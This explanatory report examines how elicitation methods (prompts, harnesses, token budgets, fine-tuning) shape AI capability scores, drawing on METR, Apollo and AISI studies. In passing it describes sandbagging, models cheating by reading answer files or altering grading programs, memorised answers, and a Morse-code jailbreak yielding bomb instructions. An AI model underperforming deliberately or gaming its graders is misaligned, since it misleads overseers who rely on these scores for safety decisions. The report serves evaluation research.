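# Elicitation and the reliability of AI capability evaluations

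## What elicitation is and what a capability score measures

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Testers give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, faulty programs to repair or a mock computer network to break into, and score it by the share it completes. Developers advertise some of these scores. Others measure dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers and governments rely on them to decide which safeguards a model needs. Elicitation is everything testers do to draw out a trained model's best performance on a task, including the wording of the request, the tools and software around the model, the computing budget and any extra training. A model can fail a test under one set of choices and pass it under another, so a safety decision based on the score also depends on those choices.

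METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the routine in an example protocol (2024). Testers first elicit the model's abilities by adjusting their set-up on a group of practice tasks. They then run the model several times on separate test tasks, each with its own limit on how much text the model may use. They score every run and combine the scores into one number. METR recommends different protective measures depending on that number and how fast it is rising. Testers don't let a model attack a real power grid, so they have to infer the danger from its score on other tasks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats these tasks as proxies: evaluators pick a harm, build tasks that resemble it, elicit the model's abilities on them, and extrapolate from the tasks to the harm.

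The decision usually depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model that crosses the "High" threshold must have robust safeguards before release, and one that crosses "Critical" needs them even during development. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. The condition about tools comes from the threshold itself, which OpenAI wrote for a "tool-augmented" model, so testing Astra without tools could not have settled whether it was Critical. OpenAI was rewriting the framework that August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI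 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the April 2025 version still supplied the definition of Critical in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

### The means of elicitation

The prompt, the text that gives the model its task, is the easiest thing for testers to change. A model asked only to find the fault in a program may guess. If the tester also asks it to write down what each part should do and then check the parts in turn, the same model may find the fault. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, lists prompts of this kind first among its techniques.

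Another way to elicit capabilities is to give the model tools. A language model that multiplies two long numbers without tools often gets a digit wrong. With access to a Python interpreter, it can write a one-line program and copy out the result. A command line or a web browser similarly extends what the model can do.

The harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software that connects a model to those tools. It gives the model tasks, tools and memory, and carries out the model's actions. A harness can fail because of simple bugs. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) gives the example of agent code that formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off part of the instructions. The model then fails a task it never received in full, and the evaluation records this as an ordinary failure.

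Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write while attempting one task, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). METR describes an agent that reasons very carefully, checks each step for mistakes, and runs out of tokens before it finishes. A larger budget would fix that problem. METR also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A larger budget wouldn't help there, but a harness that reminds the model how many tokens remain might.

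Another way to use more computing is to let the model make repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in five and each try is independent, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The extra tries are useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. Anyone can run the checks that a program must pass, but a user may need medical expertise to recognize the right medical opinion. Testers sometimes remove this difficulty by giving correctness feedback, which means telling the model during the test whether its submitted answer was right and then letting it try again.

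The last method, post-training, changes the model itself. It is training done after the model's initial large training run, and it includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the model using a comparatively small set of examples. A model that refuses to answer questions about toxins scores near zero on a toxicology test, however much it knows. METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning to remove such refusals, and someone who has stolen a model can fine-tune it as easily as its developer can.

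### One model, several gaps

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A model's average score on a fixed set of tasks is a function S(m, e, b), where m is the model, e is the elicitation method (the prompt, tools, harness, fine-tuning and rules about retries) and b is the testers' budget. A published score is the value of this function for one method and one budget.

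A measure that depends on m alone would be convenient. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, comes close, and OpenAI has proposed it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements are a large part of what a determined user would want.

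Latent capability is the best performance that a stated actor could get from a model within stated resources and time. Let R(a, t) be the collection of all pairs of method and budget that actor a can reach by date t. Then

L(m; a, t) = the maximum of S(m, e, b) over all pairs (e, b) in R(a, t).

If the testers used method e₀ and budget b₀, the elicitation gap, the difference between the model's measured score and its latent capability, is

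G = L(m; a, t) − S(m, e₀, b₀).

Testers see S only at the few points they had time to try. Nobody observes L directly, so testers have to infer everything else about the gap.

The definition must specify an actor a and a date t because almost any model, given unlimited training, becomes a different and better one. Without those limits, the maximum would describe the training rather than the model. Similarly, Redwood Research argues that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn a simple dangerous trick if a developer trained it on exactly that trick. Under the restricted definition, fine-tuning counts to the extent that a has the resources to do it at t.

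The gap between a model's measured score and the score it could reach therefore depends on who uses it and when. Suppose testers measure 40% on a set of hacking tasks. A student with an ordinary subscription, who cannot fine-tune the model or pay for long runs, could reach 45%, a gap of 5 points. A well-funded criminal group with a stolen copy could reach 70%, a gap of 30 points. If somebody publishes a better harness for free a year later and the student can then reach 60%, the student's gap grows to 20 points even though the model has not changed.

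According to AISI, actors differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of token budgets, treats scores at high budgets as information about well-resourced actors and scores at low budgets as information about misuse by people with fewer resources. Signatories to the European Union's AI Code of Practice must use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

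The date of an evaluation matters at least as much. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) cites numerous cases in which people elicited latent capabilities from a model, sometimes long after its release. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a test team to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, and suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating the evaluation works while the model is only on the developer's own servers. Once outsiders have a copy, the developer can still learn that the elicitation gap has widened but can no longer respond by restricting access. METR (2024) therefore suggests requiring measured scores to stay below a capability threshold by a safety margin that allows for this gap.

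### Why a failed test tells less than a passed one

When a model passes, the testers have shown that a specific reachable combination of method and budget works. If they conclude from a failure that the model lacks the ability, they are claiming that no combination in R(a, t) works, though they may have tried only about five.

Passing a capability test can be much stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a model can or cannot perform some dangerous task in the hands of the actor they worry about. If it can, their set-up brings the ability out 60% of the time, and if it cannot, a flaw in the test produces a false pass 2% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%. Better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence. If the set-up would reveal the ability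 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. But nobody knows whether a given set-up would reveal the ability 60% or 95% of the time.

Some failed runs show why they failed. McFadyen and colleagues ran models on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and told them after each submission whether it was correct. About 39% of the runs that never reached a right answer stopped because they used up their token budget, so they are weak evidence that the model can't do the task. In the other 61%, the model had begun to repeat itself, which is somewhat better evidence.

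In its guidelines, METR asks testers to read the record of each failed run and sort the failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as the cut-off prompt, have an easy general fix, and testers should either fix them and run the task again or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix, and they count as failures if good-faith efforts on the practice tasks did not fix them. METR places trade-offs between these two groups, where a fix for one task would do harm on another. The scheme is sensible, but METR says it consists of informed guesses, and when METR published it nobody had confirmed that failures fall naturally into these groups.

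A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. A tester who takes these failures at face value will underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI's framework says that if a model is prone to sandbagging, testers should find an elicitation method that overcomes it or else use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability.

Even honest and careful testing is incomplete. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after release. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *How Could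 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### What can push a score too high

The 97% in the example above depended on false passes being rare. If incapable models pass a flawed test 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable to only 75%.

Cheating is one source of false passes. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer file or altering the program that marks its work. A bug in the marking program can also cause a false pass by accepting a wrong solution, even when the model hasn't misbehaved.

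Leaked answers are harder to spot. If the test questions and their solutions were on the web when the developer gathered training data, the model may be reproducing memorised answers. METR suggests looking for long verbatim stretches of existing solutions, or for runs with poor reasoning but a right answer. It also warns against treating a high score by itself as evidence of memorisation, since a developer who wanted a low score could then discard every success as a leak.

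Feedback that no real user would have is a subtler case, because the model does produce the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. Retries added 9.3 percentage points when models weren't told whether their answers were correct and 25.2 points when they were. Giving that feedback requires the answer key, and someone who already has the key doesn't need the model. The same feedback is realistic when a task has a built-in check, as when a program either runs or crashes. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. When they rescored the no-feedback runs by only the first or last answer, which is arguably closer to ordinary use, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

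In the notation, the testers used a pair (e₀, b₀) outside R(a, t), so their score can exceed L, which makes the gap for that actor negative. The same test can therefore overstate what a novice could do while understating what a state laboratory could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they tend to test tools in isolation.

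### Units

Percentage points are the commonest unit for a gap, and the most treacherous. Scores cannot pass 100%, so the same improvement looks smaller the closer a model already is to the top. Imagine an elicitation method that always multiplies the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by four:

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Score multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
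| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 | 1.18 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 | 1.04 |

The method is equally effective in every row. Someone who tried it on a model scoring 50% and later on a successor scoring 95% would see the gain fall from 30 points to under 4, and might conclude that elicitation had stopped mattering. Gains also look small near zero. This is a problem for tests of weapons-making, because we hope models will score near zero on them.

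Multiplying the score does not solve the problem, as the last column shows. In the AISI study, retries added about 14 points both on HealthBench, a medical test, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair test. But they multiplied the first-submission score by 1.40 on HealthBench and by 1.27 on SWE-Bench Pro, only because the models started from a lower score on HealthBench.

The gain from elicitation can also be expressed as a multiple of training compute, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a better prompt scores as well as a model trained with five times the compute would score without that prompt, the gain is a factor of five. AISI cites research that puts the gain from elicitation techniques at between five and twenty times. The multiple is not capped at 100%, as a percentage score is, but calculating it requires knowing how scores on the task rise with training compute,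 and an error in that curve produces an error in the multiple.

The third unit is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Measuring the horizon therefore requires tasks with known human completion times, such as those in METR's suite, the longest of which take an experienced person a week. Success rates should fall along an S-shaped curve from near 100% on the shortest tasks to near zero on the longest, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a new harness moves that crossing from one hour to two, the horizon has doubled, regardless of how the average score changed. This unit also stops distinguishing between stronger models once they complete most of the longest tasks available. METR's suite had few tasks at the hard end, so results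 on a few long tasks can determine a strong model's measured horizon.

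## The first estimates of the gap, 2023 to 2025

In December 2023 four researchers estimated that common techniques for improving a finished model often helped as much as training it with at least five times the computation. Three months later METR worked hard to improve agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gained 8 percentage points, which may have been noise. In February 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a forecast that started from a model whose score nearly doubled in a better harness. These models are long out of date, but some of the predictions can now be checked.

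### Converting gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques for improving a model after its initial training run. It sorts them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (the paper's word for harnesses), solution choice and data. Solution-choice enhancements generate many answers and pick one to submit, and data enhancements produce better examples for fine-tuning. The table gives one case of each type from the survey.

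| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on maths and factual knowledge | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
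| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of attack and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Solution choice | A second model grades 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | About 10% | 1 |

The compute-equivalent gain makes these rows comparable. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the model's training compute and C′ is the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach the enhanced score without the enhancement.

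Suppose a model scores 50%, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points in its family. A new prompt raises the model's score to 57%. Without the prompt, a model would need 10^(7/10), or about 5, times the compute to score 57%, so the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. This figure depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. The same 7-point improvement would be a gain of about 25 if the increase added 5 points, and about 2.2 if it added 20.

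Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from a better training method for a model that grades solutions to maths problems. In the published experiment, about 200 times more training compute had raised scores from 52% to 72%. Training the grader on human judgements of each reasoning step, instead of on whether the final answer was right, added 8 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, that matches the gain from 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the compute.

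The estimates usually had too few data points to fit a curve, so they relied on finding a small model with an enhancement that beat a bigger model without it. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute on those tests. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

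Most of the enhancements that could be compared with extra training compute improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so far more organisations can afford improvements at that price than can afford to train a frontier model.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took every score from other people's papers. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but they consider the whole set informative about typical sizes. Several things push the estimates up. Researchers who invent a technique choose which tests to show it off on, and Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain among the comparisons available on a test. Gains also look larger when the large model used for comparison was badly trained. The figure of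 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that had probably been trained better, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. (On the eighth, the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, which made the calculation meaningless.) Some of the drop may come from the newer tests, which involved less maths. Even so, this is a large correction to the estimate for one of the best-known techniques in the survey, and for most of the others they had only one paper to go on.

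The unit is also unreliable where additional training barely helps. On one maths benchmark, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of cleaned data and majority voting, in which the model submits its most frequent answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these fitted values implausible. The unit is meaningless for many agents, because a bare language model cannot browse the web or run a program however much training it gets, so there is no C′ to estimate. Partly for this reason, the team gave no figure for several harnesses. This omission matters to anyone worried about hacking, which depends on running programs.

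The survey also did not settle how several enhancements combine. If ten enhancements, each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, simply multiplied, together they would be equivalent to a nearly ten-million-fold increase. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had almost no data. In a forecasting note for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, Eli and Joel tried to extend the survey into a trend over time, which would help a developer judge how dangerous a stolen or openly released model might become in later years. They called their results "very rough estimates" and concluded that existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous skills to replace the compute-equivalent average.

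The headline range has spread more widely than these reservations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short summary from one of the research groups behind the paper, gives 5 to 20 times at the top of the page and 5 to 30 times in its results. AISI also cites 5 to 20 times. That range mostly describes GPT-3-generation models on tests that favoured the techniques, so I would not use it to set a margin for a current model.

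### METR's work on GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment with 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, difficult science questions and a small machine-learning project. An agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on each task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and scores had stopped rising by the time agents reached it.

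METR first tested GPT-4's base model, without OpenAI's post-training, in a simple harness with two tools. The base model completed about 5% of the tasks. In the same harness, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then adopted OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and reading images. Finally, it fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At every step, the agent proposed eight actions and took the one that this copy rated highest. Together, these additions raised the score to 38%.

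The 8-point gain from METR's additions, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. METR gives a margin of error of 6 points on either side of each figure. If the two errors are independent, the real improvement could be anywhere from roughly zero to 16 points, which could be useful but is still smaller than the 25-point gain from OpenAI's post-training on these tasks. The post-training also had a larger effect when measured in odds, multiplying the odds of success by about 8, compared with about 1.4 for METR's additions.

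METR also found that OpenAI's post-training had about as large an effect as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best harness. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 from post-training. This estimate is crude because the exact compute figures are unknown and the two models may differ in other ways.

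METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they evaluate it. It also tentatively concluded that once a developer has done that training competently, it seems hard to make the model dramatically more capable, although METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

Some of METR's choices probably exaggerated the gains. It picked tasks at a difficulty where these agents were likely to differ, and it kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. It also spent just a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have raised the starting score above 5%.

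Other choices may have caused the study to miss possible gains. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 more thoroughly on ordinary office and coding skills than on skills useful to criminals, which would make improvements easier on dangerous tasks. METR had to fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service, which accepted only examples of good answers and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with a stolen copy would face neither restriction. METR also admits skipping obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the acting model on human demonstrations. But extra effort can reduce performance. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two popular open-source harnesses, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

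The meaning of "competently" has changed since then. Six months after METR's experiment, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. METR could not have tried that kind of training through a public fine-tuning service. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a successor called o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, from 2% to 24%. Because o3 is a different model, the jump does not measure how much more GPT-4 itself could have done, but it does make it risky to assume that the best post-training of one year sets a limit for the next.

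### Apollo's two forecasts

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on three tests, with separate predictions for casual and serious elicitation. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and a model must change the code so that it passes hidden checks. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

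For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in one simple harness. It had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The top public harnesses often gave a model more compute, and some used prompts written for the benchmark, with separate instructions for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again.

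The forecast itself has two steps. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the test score:

z = cx + d, and y = σ(ez + f),

where x is the release date, z the rating, y the score, σ the S-shaped logistic function, and c, d, e and f are constants fitted to the data. When they tried the method on older results from six other tests, using earlier models to predict later ones, its typical error for the best models was about 9.5 points.

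Epoch AI's review gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be set beside the forecasts for January 2026:

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven problems |

Progress on Cybench and RE-Bench was much faster than Pimpale and colleagues predicted. They had expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, and a model passed it a year earlier. They had warned that both forecasts might be too cautious, because METR had put little effort into elicitation on RE-Bench and because their own forecasting method didn't account for reasoning models such as o1. They also forecast a gap of only 11 points on Cybench, which they attributed to how few people had yet tried hard to raise scores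 on it. A small gap on a public leaderboard may therefore reflect only a lack of effort on that benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was 6 points too high. A run from February 2026 suggests that the low forecast was too low by much more. The developers of SWE-bench evaluate every model in the same minimal harness, a simple loop with a command line and no other tools. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in that harness, 76.8%. That is only 4 points below the best score in the table, whereas Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a 33-point difference between low and high elicitation.

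The harness differed from Apollo's, and the leading model was running with a high level of reasoning, a kind of extra computation that Pimpale and colleagues had deliberately excluded from their low-elicitation runs. By 2026 developers had trained models to do on their own some of what a good harness used to add, so a tester could get it by changing a setting.

### A flawed yardstick

The SWE-bench Verified figures also depend on how many of its problems a model can legitimately solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes.

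That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the 87% forecast could not have come true. Epoch AI doubts that flaws held scores down this much. It estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty, and notes that the many models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had scored that high. But a model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible.

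A ceiling near 84% would also make the 4-point gap look smaller than it is. The move from 76.8% to 80.9% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3 across all 500 problems, but by about 2.7 across only the 83.6% that would be solvable. For comparison, the better harness multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by 3.3. The forecast that the gap would widen was still wrong, but by the second calculation the gap had narrowed only modestly.

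Memorised answers make the later results even harder to interpret. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores with low elicitation to reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in the minimal harness on September 1, 2026, sixteen months earlier. If Vals AI ran all 500 problems, Opus 5 failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had faulted. It may have passed some of those by correctly guessing what the checks required. It probably passed others by remembering the published fixes, and Pimpale and colleagues were not trying to forecast improvements in memory.

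Passing a benchmark's checks can overstate a model's usefulness even when the model has not memorised anything. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers of these projects would reject roughly half of the passing repairs written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so METR does not take this as a fundamental limit on the models. More elicitation might also close some of the difference between passing the checks and being accepted by maintainers.

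### How much is left after competent training

Davidson and colleagues and METR both report large gains from a developer's own post-training. The survey's largest headline estimate, equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute, was for the improvement in following instructions when OpenAI first trained GPT-3 for that purpose. METR's 25-point jump came from similar work on GPT-4. The dispute is over how much outsiders can add afterwards. METR's best effort multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by 1.4, while the best public harness multiplied the odds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a fully post-trained model, by 3.3.

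Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since Pimpale and colleagues did little to tune their simple harness and limited it to 50 messages. I suspect the bigger reason is that the developers of the public harness knew which test they were trying to score well on.

METR kept its 195 tasks out of its development work, so its improvements had to carry over to tasks it had not tuned for. Competitors on a public leaderboard could adjust their software to one kind of problem until the score rose. A criminal with a single aim is in much the same position, provided he can tell whether an attempt has worked. METR's result is a better guide to how much a small team can improve a model's performance across many unfamiliar tasks.

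Professional testers have also kept finding gains in models that developers had already trained well. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits and reran key models, and performance improved "significantly", according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Such gains vary widely between models. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the advantage of OpenAI's own harness over a plain command line ranged from about 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5.

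## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

The best public harnesses often use more computation as well as better tools. To isolate the effect of computation, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI put every model in the same simple harness and recorded how its score rose as it used more tokens. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. Each model attempted 12 to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, five times per task with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs across all six models.

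The models could use between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. After each submission, a message prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, up to 999 times. If three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer, a second model ended the run.

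These budgets allow less work than their size suggests, because they cover everything a model reads as well as everything it writes, and an agent normally re-reads its history every time it acts. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns used about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two AISI hacking tests, both run with correctness feedback. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models attempted these, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The second is a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model attacks in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. Five models attempted it, with up to 100 million tokens.

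### What the extra tokens added

The table compares the average score at the token budget typical of published tests with the score at the expanded budget. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
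| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose less overall than Humanity's Last Exam scores, but they rose more per tenfold increase in token budget. The budget grew by only 37% for TerminalBench, compared with 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam. The TerminalBench rate is uncertain because it comes from such a small increase, but it gives no reason to think that models had stopped benefiting from more tokens.

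The FrontierMath result is weak evidence. Each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

HealthBench didn't really test what a model could do with 10 million tokens, because nearly every run ended when the model kept giving the same answer. At most 0.5% of runs used up their budget. Models might have made use of the remaining tokens if the harness had made them consult medical literature. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the flat curve may come from their harness or the grading, as well as from limits on what the models know.

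AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from around the start of July 2026, reports a much larger gain for coding. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. The difference comes mainly from the starting budget. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points start at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had solved most of the tasks they would solve.

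The 25% is also probably a relative increase. AISI gives a similar figure, 22%, for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens, which can't mean 22 percentage points if the whole rise from 64,000 to 5 million tokens averaged 11.9 points. The six models ended at about 66% on TerminalBench, so a relative increase of 25% would mean that they scored about 53% with 1 million tokens and gained 13 points.

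For TerminalBench, 1 million tokens is probably the fairer baseline for measuring the gain from a larger budget. The public leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, allowing between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that these limits correspond to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens, and they measured a gain of 1.3 points from the top of that range. But the median limit is 15 minutes, near the bottom of the range, so a standard TerminalBench score may understate performance by closer to 13 points than 1.3.

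Readers of published scores can rarely make this kind of correction. McFadyen and colleagues checked how 61 sources, including developers' announcements and leaderboards, had run these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Which curves were still rising

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more. McFadyen and colleagues measured the remaining growth as

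g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where cap is the largest budget they allowed and y(b) is the average score within b tokens. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 61.5% within 10 million. Then g = 1.5/0.301, or about 5, so if growth continued at the same rate, a budget of 100 million tokens would bring the score to about 66.5%.

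The researchers defined a plateau as a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the typical budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The other two were the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got stuck early, and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which levelled off after completing most of the steps.

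This threshold is very low for tests of this size. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count its curve as rising. Chance could easily produce two late successes for one model, but is less likely to do so for all ten. The results on SWE-Bench Pro were erratic. Claude Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it, roughly as expected if a couple of runs determined which side of the threshold a model fell on.

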